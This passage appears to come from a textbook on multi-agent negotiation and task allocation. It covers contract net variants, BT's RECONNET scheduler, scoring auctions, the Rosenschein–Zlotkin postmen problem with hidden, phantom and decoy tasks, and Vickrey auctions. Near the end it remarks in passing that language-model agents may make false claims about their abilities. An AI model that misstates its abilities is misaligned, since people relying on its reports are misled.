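These results assume that both agents care only about average earnings and know how likely each alternative is. An agent with mistaken estimates can accept a contract that loses it money. When both sides may receive other offers, even an agent with accurate estimates can misjudge its gain, because the gain depends on when the other side decides to leave. If a levelled contract sets its penalties too high, the agents may keep it even when both would be better off without it.

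Sandholm and Lesser recommend that agents set penalties for each contract rather than use a fixed amount for the whole market. They also favour letting one side announce its decision first. The second side then has no reason to wait, and the game has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side would want to deviate).

A contractor that leaves one manager for another may displace a third agent, which then leaves its own contract. Agents can even leave and remake the same contract in an endless loop. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise with time, so that agents can withdraw cheaply at first but not indefinitely. By 2001, Mitsubishi had used levelled commitment in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

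### When agents disappear

An agent that breaks down neither confirms nor pays a penalty. *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments* (Noack, Marsh and Shekh, 2015) compares five protocols in a military simulation at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. A team of agents had to destroy stationary targets, and each target was a task for one agent. The researchers varied the number of agents and the number of targets from 10 to 100 each, and ran every variation 1,000 times.

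They tested the ordinary contract net, the extended version with provisional bids, and three others:

- In the distributed contract net, every agent sends its bid to all the others. Each then works out the same ranking, so the negotiation no longer needs the manager after the announcement.
- The simple protocol is a contract net in which busy agents may bid and contractors do not report their results.
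- The hybrid protocol starts as an ordinary contract net and switches to the distributed one when an agent fails to reply.

In one test, the simulation destroyed the manager after it had announced a task. The table shows the results for equal numbers of agents and tasks, with completion rates averaged over all team sizes.

| Protocol | Tasks completed, no agents lost | Tasks completed, managers always lost | Messages for 100 agents, none lost |
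|---|---|---|---|
| Contract net | 99.97% | 0% | 19,592 |
| Extended | 99.98% | 0% | 40,158 |
| Distributed | 99.97% | 90.7% | 997,790 |
| Hybrid | 99.97% | 87.3% | 30,108 |
| Simple | 99.92% | 0% | 20,100 |

The distributed protocol's resilience requires many more messages. With 100 agents, it sends about 10,000 per task, because every agent has to contact every other, while the ordinary contract net sends about 200. The hybrid avoids most of the extra messages if nothing goes wrong, but it sent 312,022 when managers were always lost, almost as many as the distributed protocol.

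The zeros are unsurprising because a protocol that relies on the manager to choose a winner cannot work if the manager always disappears before choosing. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the extended contract net. Its contractors should base their bids on a schedule of tasks, but the simulated agents kept no schedules. Provisional bids therefore had little chance to help, and the extra phase lengthened the average auction from 2 to 3.24 time steps.

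None of the five protocols could cope with the loss of a contractor after the award. The second deadline in the confirmation protocol covers only contractors that fail before they agree. Smith's managers would have announced a lost contractor's task again, but those in the simulation repeated an announcement only when nobody bid. Noack and colleagues suggest a time limit after which the manager offers the task to others, though this could cause unnecessary delays. They also suggest separate agents that watch for failures.

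### Ten thousand managers

Sugawara, Hirotsu and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Contract-Based Task Allocation by a Large Number of Self-Interested Agents*, simulated a much larger network, with 10,000 managers and 500 contractors placed at random on a grid. Each manager knew of at least the 50 nearest contractors. A contractor took 20 to 100 time steps per task, depending on its speed, and could queue up to 20 tasks. It dropped any tasks it won while its queue was full.

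Each contractor bid the time it expected to need, counting the work already in its queue but not its pending bids. A fast contractor with a short queue could therefore quote the same short time to many managers and win all their tasks at once. Together, the contractors could complete about 9.9 tasks per time step.

The researchers first varied how many contractors each manager contacted. Announcing a task to more contractors, which should make it more likely to reach a fast one, helped only when the network was almost idle, at 0.1 tasks per time step. Even at 0.5, announcing to fewer contractors gave shorter completion times. At 10 tasks per time step, managers spread the work almost equally over the whole run whether they contacted five contractors or 50. With 50, however, tasks piled up at a few contractors at any one moment, and which contractors were overloaded changed over time.

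The simulation did not include the time agents spend reading messages and comparing bids, so wide announcements would do even worse in a real network.

Sugawara and colleagues then had managers choose among the bids partly at random. If contractor i quotes a time b_i, it wins with probability

(1/b_i^k) / Σ_j (1/b_j^k),

where the sum includes all the bidders and k determines how strongly the manager prefers short times. With k = 2, a contractor that quotes 20 time steps beats one that quotes 40 in 80% of cases. With k = 6, it wins more than 98% of the time.

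With k = 2, this rule shortened completion times considerably at loads between 3 and 9 tasks per time step. It lengthened them at loads of 1 or less, when the fastest contractors were usually free and managers had no reason to avoid them, and at loads of 10 or more, when every contractor was already busy and a poor choice meant a long wait.

Random choice also made the quoted times more reliable. Sugawara and colleagues found that when managers contacted ten contractors at a load of 9, the standard deviation of the difference between quoted and actual times fell from about 40 time steps to 23 with k = 2. At a load of 9.8, just below the network's capacity, the share of dropped tasks fell from 0.86% to 0.33%. At a load of 11, about 11% of tasks were dropped under either rule, but the load exceeded the contractors' capacity, so at least 10% had to be dropped.

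The managers in this simulation are self-interested, and Sugawara and colleagues argue that each can benefit from sometimes choosing the second- or third-best bid. That may be true when all managers do it, but a single manager might gain more by always taking the best bid while the others spread the load. The simulation did not test this possibility.

Letting managers learn from experience increased the share of dropped tasks. When they announced tasks only to the ten contractors whose past quotes had been most accurate, the share rose to 7.35% at a load of 9.8. Sugawara and colleagues think managers learned too slowly to keep up with changes in workload. Learning could still help exclude contractors that consistently give false quotes.

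They also let contractors take their pending bids into account when quoting a time, which TRACONET did not. Overall efficiency was essentially the same, because with so many managers making awards at once, queues changed too quickly for more careful quotes to make much difference.

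## British Telecom's engineers and bids judged on several criteria

British Telecom (BT) tried an alternative to levelled commitment for its field engineers. An agent that needs an engineer asks another agent to give up its contract and offers it a price on the spot, instead of paying a penalty fixed in advance. Tsang, Gosling and colleagues call this protocol RECONNET in *Retractable Contract Network for Distributed Scheduling* (2005).

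BT already had a successful central scheduler. *Dynamic Workforce Scheduling for British Telecommunications plc* (Lesaint, Voudouris and Azarmi, 2000) reports that the scheduler reached 20,000 engineers in 1998 and, together with the system it extended, was saving $150 million a year. But a central scheduler can only use the information it receives. *Retractable Contract Network for Empowerment in Workforce Scheduling* (Tsang, Gosling and colleagues, 2008) points out that local managers follow unwritten rules, make allowances for their staff's feelings, and may hold back information to get a better deal for their region. BT also hoped that staff with a say in the schedule would be more motivated.

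### Two agents in every region

Each region has a buyer responsible for its jobs and a seller responsible for its engineers. In contract net terms, the buyer is the manager and the seller is the contractor. A central coordinator, which Tsang and colleagues confusingly call the manager, sits above them. Most jobs go to engineers from the same region, but a buyer can also hire from other regions.

A job has a location, a required skill, a duration, a starting day and a price that reflects its importance. An engineer has a location, a list of free days, and a preference for each kind of work, from 1 for the most liked to 9 for the least. The agents build the schedule as follows:

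1. The buyers invite sellers to bid for their jobs.
2. For each job, a seller finds the engineers who are qualified and free. Each bid states an engineer's travelling distance and preference.
3. The buyer ranks the bids for each job and makes a binding offer to the best one.
4. The seller accepts if the engineer is still free. If several buyers want the same engineer, it takes the offer that suits it best, and the others try the next bid on their lists.

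A seller leaves out any bid that is worse than another of its own bids on both distance and preference. If one engineer would travel 10 miles with a preference of 4 and another 15 miles with a preference of 2, the seller sends both bids because it does not know how the buyer weighs the two criteria. As in the confirmation protocol, bids are not binding, so a seller can offer one engineer for many jobs without double-booking.

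A buyer tries to maximise

k₁ · value of assigned jobs − k₂ · number of unassigned jobs − k₃ · sum of preferences − k₄ · total distance − k₅ · messages + payments received − payments made.

A seller gains points for completed jobs and an even workload, and loses points for idle time and for the square of the distance its engineers travel. The coordinator sets the weight of each factor. The agents are therefore self-interested only in a limited sense, since each maximises its own score but BT decides what counts towards it.

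### Paying another buyer to release an engineer

When an earlier contract ties up the engineer that a more valuable job needs, RECONNET lets the later buyer pay for the engineer's release. Tsang and colleagues give an example in which buyer 1 cannot find anyone for job J:

1. A seller replies that one of its engineers could do J but is committed to another job, J′, for buyer 2. The engineer would travel 18 miles with a preference of 4, and the seller wants 21 points for the change.
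2. Buyer 1 works out that this bid would cost it 170 points, while completing J is worth 390. It can therefore pay up to 220 for the release, and it offers buyer 2 130.
3. Buyer 2 looks for another engineer for J′. If the replacement costs it less than 130 points, it agrees.

If buyer 2 spends 100 points on the replacement, it gains 30 and buyer 1 gains 90. Buyer 2 may have to pay a third buyer to release the replacement, but it would lose by offering more than 130. The money available shrinks along the chain, so the chain has to end. A chain can still loop, leaving two buyers waiting for each other to reply, so the software checks for loops and limits how long a buyer may keep trying.

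In one test case, three neighbouring regions had one job each but only two engineers between them, and the job in the rightmost region went undone. An engineer then became free in the leftmost region. The agents could rearrange the existing contracts to cover all three jobs only if releases were allowed.

Each release raises the combined score of those involved, so the schedule climbs towards a local optimum, as in Sandholm's trading. RECONNET allows only one release per job, although a job lasting several days might need an engineer to be released from two other contracts. Tsang and colleagues ruled out double releases because a buyer could pay for the first and then fail to get the second. They also thought that giving up two jobs to complete one would seldom be worthwhile.

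### Choosing among schedules

BT wants to complete many jobs, keep travel short and give engineers work they like, and no single schedule is likely to be best for all three. The coordinator therefore runs the negotiation repeatedly with different weights on these objectives, and a human manager chooses one of the resulting schedules. Ideally, these schedules are all Pareto optimal and include the best one for each objective and an even spread of compromises. But each run may end at a local optimum, so a collected schedule may be worse in every respect than one the agents never found.

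Tsang and colleagues tested the software with seven buyers and seven sellers, each with 150 to 300 jobs or engineers. The problems were random, and most had far more jobs than engineers. A run took 5 to 15 minutes and 50 rounds of messages. The agents typically had a first schedule after about ten rounds and spent the rest improving it. The table shows the effect of raising one weight at a time from 0.01 to 0.1, averaged over 50 experiments for each setting.

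| Weight raised | Completed jobs | Distance | Preference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.93 | 35.29 | 4 |
| Buyers' weight on distance | 20.64 | 34.74 | 5 |
| Buyers' weight on preference | 20.71 | 38.14 | 2 |
| Sellers' weight on distance | 18.57 | 30.92 | 4 |

None of the four results is better than another on all three criteria, so the weights produce real alternatives. But they are awkward to use, because the same increase in the weight on distance cut travel by less than 2% when applied to buyers and by 12% when applied to sellers. The difference probably arises because the sellers' formula squares the distance. The increase for sellers also reduced completed jobs by 11%. The table gives no units, and 21 jobs would be very few for regions of this size, so the figures for completed jobs may be percentages or come from smaller problems.

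The tests show that the protocol runs fast enough for BT and responds to the weights. They do not measure how many more jobs get done because of releases, or how the schedules compare with a central planner's. The 2008 paper repeats the 2005 table without new measurements.

BT meanwhile made more progress with FieldExchange, a system in which a central agent moves spare engineers between regions. *Intelligent Resource Exchanges* (Virginas, Ursu and colleagues, 2008) describes RECONNET's software as a prototype, while FieldExchange was already on trial and about to spread across the company. Technicians' travel time had fallen from 95 to 85 minutes. FieldExchange can also make chain moves. If sending engineers from region A to region B costs too much, it sends some from A to C and the same number from C to B. A central planner can order such a move, whereas RECONNET's buyers have to find a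 series of payments that everyone accepts.

### How a small change of weights changes the winner

RECONNET's buyers use the most common method of multi-criteria bidding, the weighted sum. The buyer converts each attribute of a bid to a score s between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight w and adds up the results:

S = w_price · s_price + w_time · s_time + w_quality · s_quality.

Suppose a buyer wants a telephone line repaired and receives three bids. A price of €100 scores 1 and €200 scores 0. Finishing at once scores 1 and taking ten days scores 0. Quality is the contractor's rating out of ten.

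| Bid | Price, time and rating | Price score | Time score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €110, 8 days, 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Y | €180, 1 day, 6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Z | €150, 5 days, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With weights of 0.40 for price, 0.40 for time and 0.20 for quality, Y wins with 0.56, ahead of X with 0.54 and Z with 0.50. If the buyer moves 0.02 of weight from time to price, X wins with 0.554 to Y's 0.546. Few buyers could say whether price should get 40% or 42% of the weight, but that difference determines whether they pay €110 and wait eight days or pay €180 and wait one.

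The price scale matters as much as the weights. Some buyers score prices relative to the bids they receive, with 1 for the cheapest and 0 for the most expensive. Using the second set of weights, X then beats Y by 0.60 to 0.46. Now a fourth contractor bids €250 for a five-day repair with a rating of 5. This bid cannot win, since Z offers the same for €100 less, but it raises Y's price score from 0 to 0.5. Y's total rises to 0.67 and it wins. A contractor in Y's position could therefore profit from persuading a friend to submit a very expensive bid, which a fixed scale would prevent.

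### Bids that no weights can select

Bid Z is Pareto optimal among the three, because it is faster than X and cheaper than Y. But no set of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. X's and Y's scores average 0.55 on each of price, time and quality, while Z scores 0.5 on each. The average of X's and Y's weighted totals is therefore always higher than Z's total, so at least one of them beats Z.

The University of Milan's *Decision Methods and Models* calls such options unsupported and notes that the weighted sum never finds them. This is a drawback for BT's coordinator, which looks for compromises by changing weights. A buyer that wants neither a slow repair nor an expensive one may well prefer Z, but no set of weights will rank Z first. Such a bid can still be worth sending. If price matters most, Z ranks second to X, and in RECONNET it would get the job if X's engineer were no longer free.

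Several other rules are available:

- **Thresholds.** The buyer sets limits on some criteria and optimises another. If the repair must take no more than six days, Z is the cheapest bid that qualifies. The difficulty is choosing the limit, since a limit of four days would leave only Y.
- **Lexicographic order.** The buyer compares bids on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. DaimlerChrysler's workpieces chose machines this way. The rule needs no weights, but a saving of one cent can outweigh a week's delay. It does not help Z, which is not the best on any criterion.
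- **Distance from an ideal point.** The buyer combines the best score on each criterion into an imaginary bid, here 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and looks for the real bid closest to it. If the largest shortfall measures the distance, X and Y are both 0.7 away and Z is 0.4 away, so Z wins. With suitable weights on the shortfalls, this rule can select any Pareto optimal bid.

In *A multi-criteria model for electronic auctions*, Kornman, Brigui and colleagues have the buyer state the value it hopes for and the minimum it would accept on each attribute. The buyer's software agent uses both to steer an auction in which sellers compete to improve their offers. People may find it easier to name a price and a date they would be happy with than to give each criterion a percentage weight.

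BT also experimented with different ways for its regional agents to choose among bids. In one prototype, a central agent took the jobs in order of importance and found the Pareto optimal engineers for each, judged by distance and skill. The buyer discarded those that broke its local rules and chose from the rest. In another prototype, the regional agents negotiated through a contract net and followed strategies that imitated human managers, with no explicit optimisation. Virginas and colleagues report early feedback that strategies gave managers a better sense of control. But they had tried optimisation only in the central system and strategies only in the distributed one, so the feedback may partly reflect who made the decisions. They give no figures on which method produced better schedules.

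### What bidders do when they know the scoring rule

So far the bids were fixed, but a contractor can often choose what to offer. If it knows how the buyer will score bids, it will design its bid to suit. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analysed this case for firms that bid both a price p and a quality q. In a scoring auction, the buyer announces a rule in advance, such as

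score = s(q) − p,

and the highest score wins. Suppose a bidder with costs c(q) wants to reach a score of t. It has to charge p = s(q) − t, so its profit is s(q) − c(q) − t. Whatever the value of t, the best quality is the one that maximises s(q) − c(q). The bidder therefore settles the quality from the rule and its own costs, without regard to its rivals, and competes through the price alone.

If s(q) is the buyer's true valuation, each bidder picks the quality that creates the largest total gain. But Che finds that the best rule for the buyer rewards quality less than the buyer values it.

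For example, suppose each unit of quality is worth €40 to the buyer. Supplying quality q costs bidder A q² euros and bidder B 2q² euros. A wins and has to match only the best score B could offer without a loss. The table compares an honest scoring rule, which credits the full €40 per unit of quality, with one that credits only €28.

| | €40 per unit | €28 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality A offers | 20 | 14 |
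| B's best score | 200 | 98 |
| Price the buyer pays A | €600 | €294 |
| A's profit | €200 | €98 |
| Buyer's gain | €200 | €266 |
| Total gain | €400 | €364 |

A's cost advantage over B grows with quality, and A keeps that advantage as profit. By asking for less quality, the buyer loses some of the total gain but captures more of what remains. The rule is better for the buyer and worse for social welfare. (Here the buyer could work out the best rule from the bidders' exact costs. In Che's model it only has an idea of how likely different costs are.)

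The buyer also has to stick to the announced rule. Once A has won with a quality of 14, raising the quality to 20 would cost A another €204 and be worth another €240 to the buyer, so both would gain from changing the contract. If bidders expect such changes, they will stop designing their bids around the rule. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, consider commitment easier in public procurement, where the call for tenders is in effect legally binding. A private buyer could sign a contract with the bidders beforehand and have a third party audit the result.

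By 2003, 38 American states were using such a rule to award large, urgent highway contracts. They added to each bid's price the number of days the work would take, multiplied by a daily cost to road users. At $15,000 a day, a bid of $5.2 million for 80 days totals $6.4 million and beats a bid of $5 million for 100 days, which totals $6.5 million. Expressing the weight in money makes it less arbitrary, because the state can estimate what a day's delay costs drivers.

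Asker and Cantillon also prove that a scoring auction is better for the buyer than setting a minimum quality and taking the lowest price. In the example, a minimum of 14 would require the buyer to pay A €392, which is B's cost of providing that quality, and would leave the buyer with a gain of €168. Even the best minimum, a quality of 10, would leave a gain of only €200. When the bids are already fixed, thresholds can keep a good compromise from being passed over, but they give contractors no reason to offer more than the minimum.

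RECONNET's sellers do not know the weights, so they submit every bid that might appeal to the buyer. This is similar to what Asker and Cantillon call a menu auction, in which suppliers offer several combinations of price and quality. The buyer never does better with a menu auction than with a scoring auction if bidding is open, or if the winner only has to match the second-best offer. If the winner must deliver exactly what it bid, either procedure can be better, depending on the buyer. Announcing the weights would also let BT's sellers rank their own engineers and send fewer bids, but a seller able to distort its answers would then know which ones to change.

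Che's bidders differ in only one respect, whereas real firms may have low fixed costs but find extra quality expensive, or the reverse. Asker and Cantillon show that one number is still enough to describe each bidder if the price is simply subtracted from the rest of the score. That number is the largest value of s(q) − c(q) the bidder can achieve. When firms differ in more than one way, such a scoring rule is no longer the best possible for the buyer, but their numerical examples suggest that it comes close. Asker and Cantillon (2010) later find that scoring auctions are better for the buyer than bargaining. Bargaining leaves more room to adapt the product, but competition in the auction lowers prices by more than that flexibility is worth.

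## Two postmen who bargain over letters, and when lying pays

BT's sellers could have gained by answering falsely if they had known how the buyers weighed the answers. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin looked for negotiation rules under which an agent gains nothing by lying, even if it knows everything about the other side. Their 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*, sets out the theory.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein first analysed their best-known example, the postmen problem, in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989). Two postmen meet at the post office in the morning, each with a bag of letters to deliver before returning there. Each wants to walk as little as possible and doesn't mind how many letters he carries. They can exchange letters before they set out, but they can't pay each other.

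### Which deals are worth discussing

*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) generalises the example. A task-oriented domain consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents, and a function c that gives the cost c(X) of doing any set of tasks X. The function is the same for every agent, doing nothing costs 0, and extra tasks never lower the cost. Every agent can do its own tasks alone, and no agent interferes with another. The two couriers do not quite fit this definition, because they started from different depots and so had different costs.

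Suppose Ann and Bob each have one letter for each of three streets that start at the post office.

| Street | Distance to Ann's address (km) | Distance to Bob's address (km) | Round trip to deliver both (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| East | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| South | 8 | 6 | 16 |

Ann would walk 26 km to deliver her own letters, and Bob would walk 24 km to deliver his. If only one of them went down each street, they would walk 30 km in total instead of 50.

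If the agents start with the task sets T₁ and T₂, a deal (D₁, D₂) redistributes all these tasks between them. Its utility to agent i is the saving c(Tᵢ) − c(Dᵢ). If they fail to agree, each does its original tasks. This outcome, called the conflict deal, has utility 0 for both.

The negotiation set contains the deals that are individually rational and Pareto optimal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a weaker form of individual rationality than Endriss and colleagues, since they require only that neither agent ends up worse off than in the conflict deal. Ann and Bob can divide their six letters in 64 ways, but only five are in the negotiation set.

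| Ann's streets | Bob's streets | Ann saves (km) | Bob saves (km) | Product of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | North, South | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| North, East | South | 12 | 8 | 96 |
| South | North, East | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| North, South | East | 6 | 14 | 84 |
| East, South | North | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Each of these deals saves 20 km in total, so Ann and Bob have only the division of the saving to argue about.

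### Bargaining by concession

The monotonic concession protocol makes them argue in rounds:

1. Both postmen propose a deal from the negotiation set at the same time.
2. They agree if one postman's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal. If this is true of both proposals, a coin toss can decide between them.
3. Otherwise, each either repeats the same proposal or makes a concession, which is a new proposal that is better for the other.
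4. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends in the conflict deal.

These rules do not determine who should concede. The Zeuthen strategy, named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who published the idea in 1930, bases the decision on how much each side can afford to risk a breakdown. If x₁ is agent 1's current offer and x₂ is agent 2's, agent 1's willingness to risk conflict is

Z₁ = (u₁(x₁) − u₁(x₂)) / u₁(x₁),

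where u₁ is agent 1's utility. The numerator is what agent 1 loses by accepting the other's offer, and the denominator is what it loses if the talks fail. (If u₁(x₁) is 0, Z₁ is set to 1.) Each agent starts with the deal it likes best. The agent with the lower value then concedes, by just enough that the other has to concede next. If the values are equal, both concede.

| Round | Ann's offer (savings for Ann, Bob) | Bob's offer (savings for Ann, Bob) | Ann's risk value | Bob's risk value | Who concedes next |
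|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 4 | 0, 20 | 16/16 = 1.00 | 16/20 = 0.80 | Bob |
| 2 | 16, 4 | 6, 14 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 10/14 = 0.71 | Ann |
| 3 | 12, 8 | 6, 14 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 6/14 = 0.43 | Bob |
| 4 | 12, 8 | 10, 10 | 2/12 = 0.17 | 2/10 = 0.20 | Ann |
| 5 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | | | Agreement |

John Harsanyi gave a justification for this formula in 1956. In round 2, Ann can save 6 km by accepting Bob's offer. If she holds out for 16 km and Bob refuses to move with probability p, her expected saving is (1 − p) × 16 km. Holding out is better only if p is below 0.625, which is her risk value.

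The negotiation has to end because there are finitely many deals, someone concedes in every round, and nobody can take a concession back. It may still take a long time, as Payne (2013) notes in *Bargaining / Negotiation*, because the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. Two postmen can divide twenty letters in more than a million ways. They also lose nothing by talking longer, unlike agents that bargain against a deadline.

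### Why they end at the highest product

Ann and Bob agreed on the deal with the highest product of savings. This follows from the risk formula, as Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, shows. Agent 1 concedes when Z₁ ≤ Z₂, or

1 − u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁) ≤ 1 − u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂).

Rearranging gives

u₁(x₁) · u₂(x₁) ≤ u₁(x₂) · u₂(x₂).

The agent whose offer has the lower product therefore concedes. In round 1, Ann's offer had a product of 64 and Bob's had a product of 0, so Bob conceded. The agents continue this way until they reach the highest product available.

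John Nash proposed the same outcome in 1950 as a fair solution to bargaining. He showed that, when the possible outcomes form a continuous range, it is the only solution that meets five conditions. The solution must leave neither side worse off than without a deal, be Pareto optimal, treat sides in identical positions the same, not depend on the units of utility, and not change when unchosen options are removed.

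The deal with the highest product of savings may not give the shortest total distance. If one deal saved Ann 10 km and Bob 1 km, and another saved them 4 km each, the products would be 10 and 16. They would choose the second deal, although it saves 3 km less in total.

The Zeuthen strategy also has a weakness in the last step. Suppose the post office has two roads, with a near house 1 km along one and a far house 2 km along the other, and both postmen have letters for both houses. Without a deal, each would walk 6 km. If they take one house each, the one who takes the near house saves 4 km and the other saves 2 km. Each offers the other the far house, so their risk values are equal and both should concede. A coin toss then decides who goes where, and each saves 3 km on average. But if Bob knows that Ann is about to concede, he can repeat his offer and be sure of saving 4 km. If both try this,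 they get the conflict deal.

In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein solved this by having each agent in this situation concede with a certain probability. The strategy is stable because the probability is chosen so that neither agent can gain by behaving differently. For the two postmen it is two-thirds. Both then refuse to concede one time in nine and lose the whole saving, so their expected saving falls from 3 km to 2.67 km.

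A simpler protocol avoids this loss. Each agent makes one proposal, the proposal with the higher product wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, notes that this protocol is stable and efficient, because an agent can do no better than propose its favourite among the deals with the highest product. He studies the slower protocol anyway because it resembles how people naturally negotiate.

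### Hiding a letter or inventing one

So far each postman has known what is in the other's bag. If the bags are closed, the postmen have to declare their letters before they negotiate, and either can lie.

In the example with the near and far houses, Bob can hide his letter for the near house. His round then appears to be only 4 km, so he would refuse to go to the far house, since that would seem to save him nothing. The deal with the highest product of savings sends Ann to the far house and Bob to the near one, where he also delivers the hidden letter. He saves 4 km for certain instead of an expected 3 km, and Ann saves only 2 km.

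Bob can also invent a letter for a house 3 km beyond the near one, which makes his declared round 12 km. Ann would not agree to deliver it, because the 8 km trip is longer than her whole round. Under the best deal, Bob therefore takes that road and delivers Ann's letter to the near house, while Ann goes to the far house. Bob turns back at the near house and again saves 4 km. Ann can't tell that the letter never existed, because Bob was supposed to deliver it.

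Either lie moves 1 km of expected saving from Ann to Bob without changing the total distance. But if both postmen hide their letters for the near house, neither can offer to take the other's. A coin toss decides who takes both letters for the far house, and both postmen still have to visit the near house. They walk 8 km in total instead of 6, and each expects to save only 2 km.

### Letting a lottery decide

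The lies work because letters come in whole units, so Bob only has to rule out a few deals to get the one he wants. A lottery allows a finer division. In a mixed deal, the agents divide the tasks into two sets and agree that agent 1 does the first set and agent 2 the second with probability p, and that they swap sets with probability 1 − p. In an all-or-nothing deal, one set contains all the tasks and the other contains none. Deals without a lottery are called pure deals.

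Suppose that combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that agents who choose the mixed deal with the highest product then split the expected saving equally and reach the lowest total cost. In an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 does everything with probability

p = 1/2 + (c(T₁) − c(T₂)) / (2 · c(T₁ ∪ T₂)).

For the near and far houses, an honest all-or-nothing deal is a fair coin toss over the whole 6 km round, and each postman expects to save 3 km. The lottery makes both of Bob's lies unprofitable:

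- If Bob hides his letter for the near house, he has to do the full round with probability 1/3. Otherwise he must still walk 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. He expects to walk 3.33 km, so he saves only 2.67 km.
- If he invents the letter for the distant house, he has to do everything with probability 3/4, because he seems to have brought more work. He then walks 6 km, skipping the false address, and expects to save only 1.5 km. The rest of the time Ann has to do the round and asks him for a letter that does not exist.

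But Bob could solve the second problem by writing a letter on the spot. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an invented task a phantom if the agent cannot produce it and a decoy if it can. The lottery may expose a phantom, so a high enough penalty deters phantoms but not decoys.

In their example of a profitable decoy, the roads form loops. Ann has letters along a 6 km circuit, and Bob's letters require 4 km. The shortest round for all the letters is 7 km. If both are honest, a lottery gives Ann the shared round with probability 9/14, and each saves 1.5 km on average. Ann then declares an extra letter for a house that she passes on her own circuit but that the shared round misses. Her own round is still 6 km, but the shared round appears to grow to 9 km. Her probability of having to do it falls to 11/18, and if the lottery gives it to her, she ignores the decoy and walks 7 km. She now saves 1.72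 km on average and Bob only 0.5 km, so their total saving falls.

The formula for p explains why this works. The agent with the higher cost has a probability above one half, and a larger shared round moves that probability closer to one half. An agent that knows its own tasks cost more than the other agent's can therefore add decoys along its usual route without risking a loss, even if it doesn't know what the other agent's tasks are.

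### Where honesty is the best policy

Whether a lie can pay depends on the cost function. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes, each contained in the one before:

- **Subadditive:** c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). Combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately. This holds for the postmen because, at worst, they can do one round after the other. It would fail if they did not have to return to the post office. Two houses 1 km away in opposite directions would then cost 1 km each, but 3 km together.
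- **Concave:** if X is part of Y, adding tasks Z to Y costs no more than adding them to X. Postmen's rounds meet this condition if the roads branch but never form a loop. The loops in the decoy example break it, since the extra house added nothing to Ann's round but 2 km to the larger one. Queries to a shared database are also concave, because agents can reuse each other's results.
- **Modular:** c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). Tasks affect each other's cost only when they are the same task. An example is sending faxes, if the only cost is a fixed charge for connecting to each number.

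The table shows which lies can pay when agents choose the deal with the highest product.

| Cost function | Pure deals | Mixed deals | All-or-nothing deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding, decoy | Decoy |
| Concave | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding | None |
| Modular | Hiding | Hiding | None |

For subadditive costs, the last two columns assume a penalty for phantoms. "Can pay" means that the lie benefits the liar in at least one situation, though not necessarily in most.

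In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured that undiscoverable lies would never benefit the liar under any mixed deals. Their 1996 paper contains a counterexample with six houses, each at the end of its own road, 1 km from the post office. Each postman has letters for five houses, four of which are the same, so honest agents save 4 km each. If Ann hides a letter for one of the shared houses, the mechanism can pick a mixed deal in which she visits that house and one other with probability 3/4. When she does, she delivers the hidden letter without traveling any farther, and her expected saving rises to 4.5 km. With an all-or-nothing deal, she would more often have to make a special trip for it and would save only 3.83 km.

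All-or-nothing deals therefore give the best protection against lying, but one postman does all the walking, so the letters may arrive later than if the two worked in parallel. Both must also trust the lottery and care only about average distance. The guarantee of honesty fails in most real towns, because their roads form loops. The lies considered here also concern only which tasks an agent has. Both postmen can work out the length of any round from the same map, whereas contractors usually have private costs, and language-model agents may also make false claims about their abilities.

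### Paying the second-lowest price

Payments can divide a gain as finely as a lottery, but they give agents a reason to misstate their costs. In the TRACONET example, the centre that bid its true cost of €50 received €70, halfway between its bid and the manager's maximum of €90. If it had bid €64, just below its rival's €65, it would still have won and received €77.

In 1961, William Vickrey analysed a rule that removes this incentive. The lowest bidder wins but receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. The cheaper centre receives €65 whether it bids €40, €50 or €64, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If it bids €70, it loses the contract and a profit of €15. The other centre could win by bidding €45, but it would receive €50 for a job that costs it €65.

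More generally, let m be the lowest bid among a contractor's rivals. If the contractor wins, it receives m, so winning is profitable only when its cost is below m. A bid equal to its cost wins in exactly those cases. The contractor does not have to guess what the others will bid, and the task goes to the contractor with the lowest cost. The argument assumes that contractors do not collude and that taking on the task does not change the cost of any other task.

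Bidding marginal cost fails when a manager auctions linked tasks one after another. Suppose two parcels have to go to the same village. A van driver needs €10 to deliver one parcel and €2 more for the second. A cyclist can carry only one parcel at a time and needs €8 for each trip. If both bid their current marginal costs, the cyclist wins each parcel in turn with a bid of €8 against €10. The deliveries cost €16, although the van driver could have made both for €12.

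The van driver can do better by bidding €6 for the first parcel. The driver wins, receives the cyclist's bid of €8 and loses €2. The second parcel now adds only €2 to the driver's costs, so the driver wins it, receives another €8 and gains €6. The total profit is €4, compared with nothing for honest bids. But if a third contractor offers to take the second parcel for €1, the van driver is left with the €2 loss. The best bid for the first parcel therefore depends on a guess about the second auction, although the second-price rule was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

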